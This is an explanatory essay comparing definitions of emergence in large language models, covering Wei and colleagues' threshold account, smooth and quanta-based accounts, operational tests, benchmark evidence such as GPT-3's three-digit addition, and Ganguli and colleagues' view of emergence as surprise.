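# Definitions of emergence in language models: threshold, smooth, monogenic and operational accounts compared

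## What a definition of emergence has to specify

In research on large language models, "emergence" is the name for the appearance of new abilities as the models grow. Arithmetic is the stock example. OpenAI released its GPT-3 models in 2020 in several sizes. The small ones almost never added two three-digit numbers correctly and the largest one usually did, although nobody had programmed any of them to add. Researchers broadly agree that this happened. They disagree about whether the change was sudden, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether it was a change in the models or an effect of the test, and so they disagree about what the word should mean. ("Ability" and "capability" are interchangeable in this literature. Both stand for something a model can do, judged by its performance on a task.)

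### Prediction, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. For example, after "for i in range", a model of Python code rates an opening bracket as a likely continuation (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*). The network learns such patterns in training instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, it starts as a mathematical function full of random numbers, called parameters, and the training algorithm adjusts them so that the network gets better at turning inputs into the desired outputs. A model also does addition by predicting tokens.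 When a user types a prompt such as "457 + 385 =", perhaps after a few solved sums (a "few-shot" prompt), the model has added correctly if it continues with 842.

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 4.6 if that probability was one in a hundred, about 0.69 if it was one half, and zero if the model was certain. A model's loss is the average over a large body of text, so lower is better. Even a perfect predictor's average loss would be above zero, because language is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "she opened the", for example, so the predictor has to divide its probability among them. A model's excess loss is the amount by which its loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor.

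Researchers measure scale, the size of the training effort, by the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The three usually rise together, but not always. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that DeepMind's Chinchilla model has a quarter as many parameters as its Gopher model but took a similar amount of compute to train.

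Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall, and in the form that Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, use for a fixed amount of training data it is a power law plus a constant:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the floor, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. The second term is the excess loss. If α is 0.1, a tenfold increase in parameters cuts the excess loss by about a fifth, and halving it takes roughly a thousand times as many parameters. The loss falls slowly but steadily, and Wei and colleagues note that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers rely on this steadiness. According to Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, they typically test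 training strategies in small runs and extrapolate the results to the full-sized run.

### Smooth loss, uneven scores

People usually want to know whether a model can translate, add, or answer questions about law, rather than what its loss is. They test this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Many of the examples in the debate about emergence come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. A benchmark score means little without its chance level, the score that random guessing would get. On a test with four options per question, the chance level is 25%, so a score of 25% is no evidence that the model knows any of the answers. When the model has to write its own answer, the chance level is close to zero. For example, a model that gave the same answer to every sum of two three-digit numbers would be right at most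 once in 900 tries on average.

Scaling curves and learning curves are both common and easy to confuse. A scaling curve plots loss or performance against scale, and each point is a separate model trained from scratch. A learning curve plots loss or performance against training steps within one run, so all its points come from the same model. A sudden rise on a learning curve means that one network changed quickly during training, while a sudden rise on a scaling curve means that two finished models of neighbouring sizes differ a great deal. Evidence of one kind does not automatically carry over to the other. For example, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses "abrupt learning", a plateau in the loss that ends in a sudden drop during training, which is a feature of learning curves.

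Loss falls smoothly as language models scale, but scores on some tasks stay at chance over a wide range of scales and then rise. This contrast is the puzzle behind the debate over emergence. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on a BIG-Bench arithmetic test over several orders of magnitude of training compute. Performance then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and at 10²³ for LaMDA (68 billion). Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count 137 emergent abilities in Wei and colleagues' paper.

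Loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns some abilities suddenly, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a body of text. The digits of three-digit sums are a tiny share of those tokens, so a model could suddenly learn addition without visibly changing the average. The smooth curve may even be the sum of many such sudden gains. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual answer tokens during training on a synthetic task. It found that each token contributed to the fall in loss mainly within its own short window, and that these contributions, spread over different windows, added up to the aggregate curve. But a smooth average is equally consistent with gradual changes, so the scaling law alone does not settle whether a given score reflects sudden or gradual learning.

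### From physics to machine learning

Berti and colleagues trace the word "emergent" to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877, but machine-learning researchers cite *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that one could therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. Large aggregates of particles do not behave as an extrapolation from a few particles would suggest; instead, "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear". Anderson's examples include the ammonia molecule, which flips back and forth between two mirror-image shapes; sugar molecules, which are too large to flip; crystals; and superconductors. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before anyone explained it.

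In this older sense, emergence is a relation between a whole and its parts, and it is everywhere. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review covering physics, biology and the social sciences, takes novelty as the defining feature, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Unpredictability and discontinuity often accompany novelty, but McKenzie holds that nobody has established that either is necessary or sufficient. By this standard, as CSET remarks, all of deep learning is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and every ability comes out of training. That is true, but it doesn't explain what sets three-digit addition apart from abilities that improve steadily.

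The narrower usage took shape in 2021 and 2022. In a blog post inspired by Anderson, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt defined emergence as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale" (quoted by CSET). This definition compares a large system with a small one, rather than a whole with its parts. Steinhardt did not require the change to be sharp. Packing more uranium together produces a sudden nuclear reaction, whereas division of labour develops gradually as a population grows. He counted both as emergence but reserved the term "phase transition" for sharp cases like uranium. A few months later, Wei and colleagues adapted his definition to language models but dropped this distinction. They describe an emergent ability as one where performance stays near random up to a critical threshold of scale, and they call the change a phase transition.

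In physics, a phase transition is mathematically sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system, as Anderson stressed and McKenzie repeats in discussing language models. Every real model is finite, and every scaling curve has gaps between its points, so "sudden" can only mean steep compared with something. Anyone who uses the word should specify that comparison.

### Four questions

*Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) lists several rival definitions of an "emergent property" then in use. Two of them are opposites, since one covers properties for which the model saw no training data and the other covers properties that the model learned from its training data. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a long survey of open problems, also calls for a tighter and more formal definition.

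Much of the confusion about emergence comes from incomplete definitions. O'Brien and colleagues treat emergence as a property of a combination of model, task, metric and prompt, rather than of a model alone, because changing any one of them can make the effect vanish. Their list is a good start, but it leaves out what counts as a jump. A complete definition has to specify what emerges, along which axis, by which measure and by which criterion. Three-digit addition shows how much each of these choices matters.

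A definition of emergence has to specify what emerges. It could be an ability, such as addition, or only a score on a test, which may not measure a single ability. For example, the arithmetic test on which the scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA rose sharply pools three-digit addition with three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, so its curve does not measure addition alone. What emerges could also be something smaller, such as the single prediction that "8" follows "457 + 385 =", or a combination of skills, because a model that adds correctly has to read the format, add within columns and carry. A claim that is true of the combination may be false of every skill in it.

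A definition of emergence has to specify an axis, the quantity that grows. The usual candidates are parameters, data and compute. On the arithmetic test, LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters as GPT-3 and four to five times as much compute, so neither quantity gives a single emergence point for both families. Du and colleagues propose pre-training loss instead, which puts two models with the same loss at the same point on the axis regardless of their size or length of training. The axis can also be training steps, in which case the claim is about a learning curve. Whatever the axis, calling an ability emergent requires comparing performance at different points along it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a hypothetical world in which people had only ever used sufficiently large models. Although the models would be the same as ours, people there couldn't call an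 ability emergent in this sense because they wouldn't know how small models perform.

A definition of emergence has to specify how answers are scored. Arithmetic is usually scored by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. A model that answers 843 instead of 842 then gets the same zero as one that answers with an unrelated word. A measure with partial credit would separate them, and so would the probability the model gives to the correct answer. That probability could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without raising the exact-match score. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes at which the ordinary scores had not moved.

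The last item, and the one authors most often leave out, is the criterion, the rule that turns a set of measurements into a yes or a no. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If "having the ability" means beating the best fixed guess, the 6-billion-parameter model already has it, since 1% is nine times what that guess would score. If it means getting at least one sum in twenty right, the ability emerges at 13 billion. If it means being right more often than wrong, it emerges at 175 billion. The same measurements therefore give three different emergence points, which span nearly a factor of thirty in parameter count.

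A criterion can also concern what informed people expected beforehand, or the shape of the curve rather than its height, for example how far the scores depart from a straight line. The GPT-3 results are a poor basis for judging shape because the family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and three points cannot show whether the score jumped somewhere in that gap or rose steadily across it.

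### Definitions and explanations

The threshold account of Wei and colleagues defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Ganguli and colleagues (2022) emphasize surprise, in that developers can forecast a model's loss but not its particular abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argue that the apparent jumps come from the choice of measure and from weak statistics, but they don't offer a rival definition.

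Two other accounts explain how scaling works, and a definition of emergence has to be inferred from them. Arora and Goyal (2023) derive from the scaling laws a gradual rise in competence on skills and combinations of skills, which they call "slow emergence". *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) offers one way to turn this smooth account into a definition, and observes that emergence in that sense involves no phase transition. Michaud and colleagues suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not, and that many abrupt acquisitions add up to a smooth loss curve. A prediction that depends on one quantum is monogenic, and one that depends on several is polygenic.

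Operational accounts define emergence by specifying a measurement and the cut-off to compare it with. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this type, with a tolerance they fixed in advance. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) gives another operational definition, which compares the reduction of entropy (uncertainty) over a whole sequence with the reduction for individual tokens. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that any cut-off on a performance curve can show emergence without evidence about what has changed inside the model.

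## An ability that small models lack and large models have

In a June 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". Most discussions of emergence in language models start from this definition. Berti and colleagues call it the first written specifically for language models and the most widely used. According to McKenzie, the survey had more than 5,500 citations after four years.

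In the threshold account, Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They add that performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above it, and that extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted the ability. According to Shu and colleagues, the new elements of the account are unpredictability and the size of the increase, neither of which the definition mentions. Later writers often merge these claims. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, defines emergent abilities as ones that smaller models lack and that "appear suddenly" once size or compute crosses a threshold.

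None of the three guarantees the other two. Suppose that having an ability means answering more than half of the questions correctly, and that models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion parameters score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The ability is absent in the five smaller models and present in the largest. But the curve has no flat stretch, and anyone who had seen the first four scores could have predicted the last.

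A flat-then-rising curve implies that an ability was absent and then present only if "present" means no more than "well above chance". A score that stays at 25% and then climbs to 40% fits that curve, but if the pass mark is 60%, even the largest model lacks the ability. Extrapolation can also fail when no ability is absent and there is no threshold. Wei and colleagues list 27 BIG-Bench tasks on which models beat chance but scores do not correlate with scale, so a small model's score is a poor guide to a large model's.

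### From absence to unpredictability

Wei and colleagues nevertheless present unpredictability as a consequence of the definition. Smaller models lack emergent abilities and larger models have them, and "thus they cannot be predicted" by simple extrapolation. Written out in full, the argument needs a premise that they leave unstated:

1. Smaller models lack the ability.
2. Larger models have it.
3. If smaller models lack an ability, their scores contain no trend that one could extend to larger models.
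4. Therefore, nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

Premise 3 is false in general, as the steadily rising scores above show. The argument works better if premise 1 says that every smaller model scores exactly at chance. Then the scores have no trend, and extending them predicts chance performance at every larger size. But this rules out only prediction by extending that particular score. The word "simply" in the survey may limit its claim to that method.

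Real scores are also only near chance, and small differences from chance can show a trend. For example, GPT-3 scored 1% on three-digit addition at 6 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion. A straight line through these two points, plotted against the logarithm of model size, gives roughly 30% at 175 billion. A straight line through the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) gives 99%. The actual score was 80%. Two points are far too few for a serious forecast, but both lines predict a large improvement, and whether 80% looks surprisingly good or slightly disappointing depends on which line is extended.

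Wei and colleagues also use "unpredictable" to mean that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in training and that nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do. Both points are true, but they would be equally true if every scaling curve were a straight line.

### The evidence of 2022

The survey mostly collects results that other groups had published. The table shows some of the emergent abilities the survey lists, with the model in which each first appeared.

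| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
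| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

MMLU (Massive Multi-task Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on subjects such as law, history and mathematics. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest model in each family, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that answering knowledge questions across many subjects requires a model above a threshold size.

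Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so chance is 50%. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or next-token training objective was the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. So when no existing model can do a task, the threshold account can't determine whether the ability is emergent, because performance may rise only in models larger than any yet trained.

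TruthfulQA measures whether models answer truthfully, and its designers chose questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong. No GPT-3 model beat chance on it, and neither did small Gopher models, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance. The survey classifies this ability as emergent, but it lists a BIG-Bench task with nearly the same name, "truthful qa", among the 27 tasks where performance is above chance and unrelated to scale.

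Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it doesn't help, or does harm, until the model is large enough. One example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. In LaMDA, it beat ordinary prompting only at about 10²³ FLOPs. Another is instruction fine-tuning, extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, which hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped those with around 100 billion.

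This extension loosens the definition considerably, because "absent" now means that the difference between two scores is zero or negative, rather than that a single score is near chance. If direct answering improves slowly with scale, and chain-of-thought answering starts lower but improves faster, the two curves cross at some scale. Chain-of-thought then counts as an emergent technique, even though both curves are smooth and neither has a threshold.

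The survey's largest body of evidence is its sorting of 210 BIG-Bench tasks. It labels 67 of them emergent, 58 smoothly increasing and 45 flat, with 40 left over for reasons such as noise. The sorting relies on the shape of the curve because the one-sentence definition can't separate the emergent abilities from the smoothly increasing ones. A model with two parameters can't do any of these tasks, so smaller models "lack" both kinds of ability. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post from the following year, Wei concedes that the definition is trivially true of most tasks. Wei credits Tal Linzen with the suggestion of specifying a minimum model size, but treats the problem as a quibble that few people raise. The problem is more serious than that, because without a minimum size the definition covers practically everything that language models learn to do.

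Arithmetic tasks are spread across this classification. "Simple arithmetic" is smoothly increasing, "modified arithmetic" is emergent, and "multistep arithmetic" is flat. Another task, named just "arithmetic", emerges at one billion parameters, which fits none of its categories. The thresholds belong to particular tests, so there is no single scale at which arithmetic emerges.

### Borderline scores, gaps and dips

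On a long test, a score two points above chance is decisive evidence that a model is not purely guessing. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a guesser's score has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, and a score of 27% is more than five standard errors above the chance level of 25%. The BIG-Bench task about logical arguments has only 32 questions, so each right answer is worth about three points and a two-point difference cannot occur.

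But statistical significance doesn't settle whether the ability is present. A model would score 27% on MMLU if it knew fewer than 3% of the answers and guessed the rest. *NRGPT* (2025), which presents an alternative to the standard GPT architecture, reports 25% for GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters and 29.3% for a model with 125 million. The higher score corresponds to knowing about 6% of the answers. It would be odd to say either that this model can answer exam questions in 57 subjects or that it has none of that ability.

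Wei and colleagues' wording doesn't settle such cases, because a score can fall between "near-random" and "substantially above random". They acknowledge that "near-random" is subjective, and two of them made the BIG-Bench judgments together. Elsewhere they discount a GPT-3 score of about 55% on Word in Context because it didn't hold up on the test set and didn't seem to result from scale. But their table can list an ability as present in a model that is far from reliable at it. It lists three-digit addition as emerging in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which got about 92 sums in 100 wrong. *Large Language Models and Emergence* instead puts the sudden improvement at 175 billion parameters.

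In several of the survey's examples, only the largest model tested beat chance. This was true of Gopher on TruthfulQA, PaLM on Word in Context, and GPT-3 on a test of applying concepts such as compass directions to a grid described in text. A single point above chance is compatible with a threshold, but also with a steady climb that has just begun or with some peculiarity of that model. Testing a still larger model from the same family could distinguish these possibilities.

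Like GPT-3, other model families have gaps between sizes that would make a steady rise look like a jump. Gopher has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, and training compute rises about 43-fold across that gap. In Chinchilla, compute rises about 66-fold between the 7.1- and 70-billion-parameter models. PaLM has only three sizes. LaMDA has 13, but its developers also varied the amount of data, training the 29-billion-parameter model on 132 billion tokens and the 68-billion-parameter model on 292 billion. LaMDA's arithmetic score jumps at the larger model, so more data may have contributed as much as more parameters.

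Wei accepts part of this criticism in the blog post. A model with 1,000,000 parameters would hardly score 50% if one with 1,000,001 scored 90%, and with enough intermediate sizes the curve might well be smooth. Wei replies that performance would still be flat below some scale and rising above it, and that the flat points would not predict the rise. That is a reasonable position, but it gives up a good deal. What remains is a bend in the curve, which is weaker than the "phase transition" of the original survey. Wei also rejects the complaint that the logarithmic scale axis creates the jumps, because GPT-3's rise in arithmetic between 7 and 13 billion parameters is visible on a linear axis too. (The blog post's longest reply concerns the choice of metric, which is a separate dispute.)

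Performance that falls and then rises is the most awkward case for the defining sentence. Wei describes tasks on which scores decrease over several model sizes and then rise sharply, and calls this "a great example of emergence". If the smallest models beat chance and the middle-sized ones do not, the ability is present, then absent, then present again, which contradicts the sentence. If the scores fall below chance, "absent" is a poor description. A model that gets 30% on two-option questions has learned something that leads it systematically to the wrong option, since reversing all its answers would give 70%. Extrapolation clearly fails in this case, because the trend among the smaller models is downward. Calling it emergence therefore makes sense only if unpredictability matters more to the definition than absence.

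### The threshold moves with the training recipe

Wei and colleagues write that the scale at which an ability emerges is "not an immutable property of the ability" and that better data, architectures or training methods could lower it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The possible reasons they give are that PaLM's training data included more code and more languages than LaMDA's and that PaLM splits numbers into digits. Nobody tested these factors separately, because retraining models of that size would have cost too much. Instruction following first appeared at 68 billion parameters but soon worked in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

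Since then the thresholds have fallen much further. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 69% on MMLU for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and credits the innovation entirely to the training data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports 52.8% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about 290 times fewer than the GPT-3 model in which Wei and colleagues saw MMLU emerge. In the same table, Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters lacks the ability despite being larger, scoring 26.3%, which is close to chance.

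The same two models are even further apart on grade-school maths word problems with chain-of-thought prompting, where Qwen scores 59.6% and Gemma 2.2%. Qwen's score shows that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can work through multi-step problems in writing. It doesn't strictly refute the survey's claim, which was about the advantage of chain-of-thought prompting over direct answering, because the Qwen team gives no direct-answer score.

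One could defend a fixed threshold by measuring scale in training compute, which is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter per token. The Qwen team trained the small Qwen model on about 36 trillion tokens, which took around 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, or about two-fifths of the figure for the largest GPT-3. Although the model has few parameters, its result is therefore compatible with a compute threshold of about 10²³ FLOPs.

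*SYNTH* (2025) is harder to reconcile with that defence. It describes a synthetic dataset that the French company Pleias built by expanding 50,000 Wikipedia articles into problems and worked solutions. A model with 321 million parameters, trained on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this data, began to score above chance on MMLU within two hours. By the same estimate, its whole training run took at most 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, whereas the models in Wei and colleagues' survey still scored at chance at 10²². Pleias reports that *Monad* (2025), its model with 56 million parameters, also performs well above chance.

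There are two objections to this comparison. The first is that other models wrote the training data, and the whole project used 20,000 hours of processor time, against fewer than 1,000 for the final training runs. The second is that Pleias designed the data to teach the kind of exercise that MMLU contains, whereas emergence was originally interesting partly because developers had not trained for the tasks. Both objections are fair, but they imply that the outcome depends on the training data as well as the amount of compute.

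Addition gives the most extreme figures. Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to build the smallest transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. The first entries had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and the smallest trained entry on the leaderboard has 62. Several participants noticed a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, which looked like a threshold until better methods worked with fewer. In one entry, evindor changed the order and mix of the training examples and raised the success rate across random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's starting weights and data order) from about 10% to 100%. These networks can only add, but they show that addition itself doesn't need billions of parameters. GPT-3's threshold reflects how well a general model picks up addition from ordinary text.

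Ok and Lee (2026) found something similar for factual questions in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*. They had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write facts directly into a table with 0.94 million parameters, without any training. The table answered 50.8% of four-option science questions correctly, while a transformer more than three times as large, trained from scratch on 3,358 such questions, answered 29.8% correctly.

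The definition still holds given these results if it states its dependence on the recipe, which includes the data, the architecture, the training objective and the rule by which data grows with model size. An ability, as measured by a given test, is emergent for a given recipe and range of scales if models trained with that recipe score near chance in the lower part of the range and well above chance in the upper part. Under this definition, "MMLU emerges at around 100 billion parameters" is true of a few model families from 2020 to 2022 but false of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports MMLU scores for Qwen2.5 that rise from 47.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 60.9% at 1.5 billion, 74.2% at 7 billion and 83.3% at 32 billion. No model in that range scores near chance, so Wei and colleagues would presumably have classified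 the task as "smoothly increasing".

Even the relative definition assumes that every model has a definite scale, which some recent models lack. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral made a model with 3 billion parameters by repeatedly removing parts of a 24-billion-parameter parent and training what was left to imitate the parent's predictions. The small model scores 70.7% on MMLU and the parent 81.0%, which suggests that a network can hold an ability at a much smaller size than the one it was first trained at. The small model's scale is much smaller than its parent's when measured by parameters, but larger when measured by all the compute used to make it, including the parent's.

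## Emergence as surprise

Four months before Wei and colleagues' survey, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic made predictability central to the subject in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argue that developers can predict how a model's loss will fall as they spend more on training, but cannot list in advance what the model will be able to do. The predictable fall in loss makes large models a safe investment, so companies build them without quite knowing what they are building.

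### Smooth in general, abrupt in particular

Ganguli and colleagues call the predictable half "smooth, general capability scaling". By this they mean that loss on a broad range of text falls predictably if developers increase parameters, data and compute in the right proportions, and that this fall tends, on average, to come with better scores on many tasks. They add in a footnote that neither claim implies smooth scaling on any particular task.

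The unpredictable half has three parts. "Abrupt, specific capability scaling" means that performance on a single task can rise suddenly and unexpectedly with scale. The overall loss can still change smoothly, much as a seasonal average is steadier than daily weather. Inputs are open-ended, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until someone tries the right prompt. Outputs are also open-ended, and hard to predict even for a given prompt. Only the first part concerns how models change as they grow. Open-ended inputs and outputs would make a single model surprising even if nobody had trained a smaller one.

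Ganguli and colleagues give three examples of abrupt scaling, all from other groups' results. The first is GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, which jumps from 8% to 80%. The second is MMLU, where Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters score below 30% and the 280-billion-parameter model scores 60%. The third comes from Google models that write short computer programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

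The programming example is weaker than it looks, because a steep rise at the end of a curve is poor evidence that nobody could have predicted it. Suppose the share of correct programs is simply proportional to the number of parameters. A model with 0.68 billion parameters would score 0.06%, one with 6.8 billion 0.6%, one with 68 billion 6%, and one with 138 billion about 12%. The score would gain six points as the parameter count grew a hundredfold and another six when it doubled, which looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis. But anyone who had noticed the proportionality would have forecast 12%, one point below the real result. The two published scores aren't enough to establish whether the smaller models followed such a line.

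### A task nobody had tested

The paper's own experiment concerns a different sort of surprise. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. They oppose this use and chose it because the harm would be obvious. Their data came from the news organisation ProPublica and covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with each defendant's COMPAS score and whether they reoffended. COMPAS is a commercial algorithm that estimates the risk of a new offence within two years. They gave the models the short descriptions that an earlier study had given to human volunteers, in versions with and without the defendant's race.

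Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Including race in the description did not significantly change the model's accuracy, but it did affect its errors. ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future offenders 1.92 times as often as white defendants. For the largest language model, this ratio was 1.5 without race in the description and 2.21 with it, although the model made fewer such errors than COMPAS about both groups. The ratio began to rise at around 12 billion parameters, and Ganguli and colleagues describe the rise as smooth.

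There was no jump in this experiment. The result was surprising because nobody had built the models to assess defendants or checked whether they could. If someone had tested the smaller models first, the trend would have suggested the result. The same paper reports that the toxicity of generated text increases smoothly with model size, and that language models gradually become usable as simple recommendation systems, a finding it introduces with the word "surprisingly".

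Ganguli and colleagues set out this thesis without defining emergence. They use "emerge" as an ordinary verb, in two different ways. Performance on a task can emerge "unpredictably and abruptly", while harmful abilities can "emerge quietly in unexpected ways". In both cases, people did not expect the result. The paper also mentions, in a parenthesis, harmful capabilities "that will not exist in smaller models", which is very nearly the sentence that Wei and colleagues later made into a definition. Ganguli and colleagues can fairly be credited with the idea of emergence as surprise, but a definition based on it has to be built from their examples.

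### Sharpness and unpredictability

Sharpness is a property of a curve, while unpredictability also depends on the observer. Once someone has fixed the axes and measured enough points, the curve is either steep in some region compared with the rest or it isn't, whatever anyone expected. A model's score is unpredictable for an observer if their method, applied to the data they have, misses the score by more than a stated margin. Observers with different data or methods can therefore reach different conclusions about the same curve. For instance, the two straight lines fitted to GPT-3's addition scores led to very different forecasts.

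Sharpness and surprise can occur separately. Water freezes sharply at 0 °C, but people who have seen it happen aren't surprised the next time. Likewise, a laboratory that retrained the GPT-3 series from the original recipe would see the same sharp rise in addition accuracy between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but would expect it. In the recidivism experiment, by contrast, the curve was gradual but still surprised people.

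The recidivism case also shows that "unpredictable" covers two failures. An observer may extrapolate from small models on a given task and get the wrong answer, or may never think of the task at all. Better forecasting can fix the first failure, but the second calls for wider testing, because nobody can forecast results on a test that nobody has thought of. Both failures matter when Ganguli and colleagues warn that developers may deploy systems without knowing what those systems can do, but the second seems to me harder to fix.

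### Attempts to forecast an ability

Two methods aim to predict a specific ability while the available models still seem to lack it. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell et al., 2024) describes one. Models fine-tuned on a task start to score above chance at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers this emergence point further. Snell and colleagues therefore fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a formula for how the emergence point shifts, and extrapolated it to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate the scale at which ordinary prompting will start to work.

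They tried this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and grade-school maths problems, on which larger open models had already succeeded. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is progress on a problem that Wei and colleagues had treated as closed to simple extrapolation, but the range is short. Training compute rises about thirteenfold between the GPT-3 models with 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a method limited to a factor of four could not have predicted the larger model's abilities from the smaller model. The four benchmarks also tested the method on known answers, since the larger models already existed.

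In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which first appeared in 2023, Hu and colleagues measured success rates too low for a normal test to detect. A normal test gives a model one or a few tries at each problem, so a success rate of one in 10,000 looks the same as zero. Their procedure, PassUntil, keeps generating answers until one passes and estimates the success rate from the number of tries. Small models that seemed to score zero turn out to have tiny success rates, which follow a trend that researchers can extend to larger models. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues predicted its code-writing performance with a deviation of 0.05%.

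This forecast was made before the outcome existed, and it was very accurate. But a model of 2.4 billion parameters is small, and the method needs more computation as successes become rarer, which is where it is most interesting. At a success rate of one in a million, a model needs a million tries on average to produce one success. The method also requires an automatic way to recognise a correct answer, which is easy for code but difficult for tasks such as persuasion.

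Both methods begin with a chosen task, so Anthropic would not have learned from either that its models could assess defendants unless someone there had already thought to check.

### Whether a forecast ends emergence

If an emergent ability is one that nobody predicted, then it stops being emergent as soon as somebody predicts it, which sounds absurd. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can suddenly do long division, and the next day a researcher shows that a method like that of Snell and colleagues, applied to last year's small models, would have forecast it. Under this definition, the ability would no longer be emergent, even though the model has not changed.

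One could accept that whether an ability is emergent depends on who is observing it and when. Words such as "unexplained" and "unsolved" work in the same way. A problem stops being unsolved when someone solves it, but the problem itself doesn't change. "Emergent" would then need a date and an observer, as in "emergent for OpenAI in 2020, given its smaller models". This is worth recording, particularly for anyone who wants to know how often new abilities surprise developers. But it doesn't help sort abilities into kinds, because the same ability could be emergent for one company and expected by a better-informed competitor.

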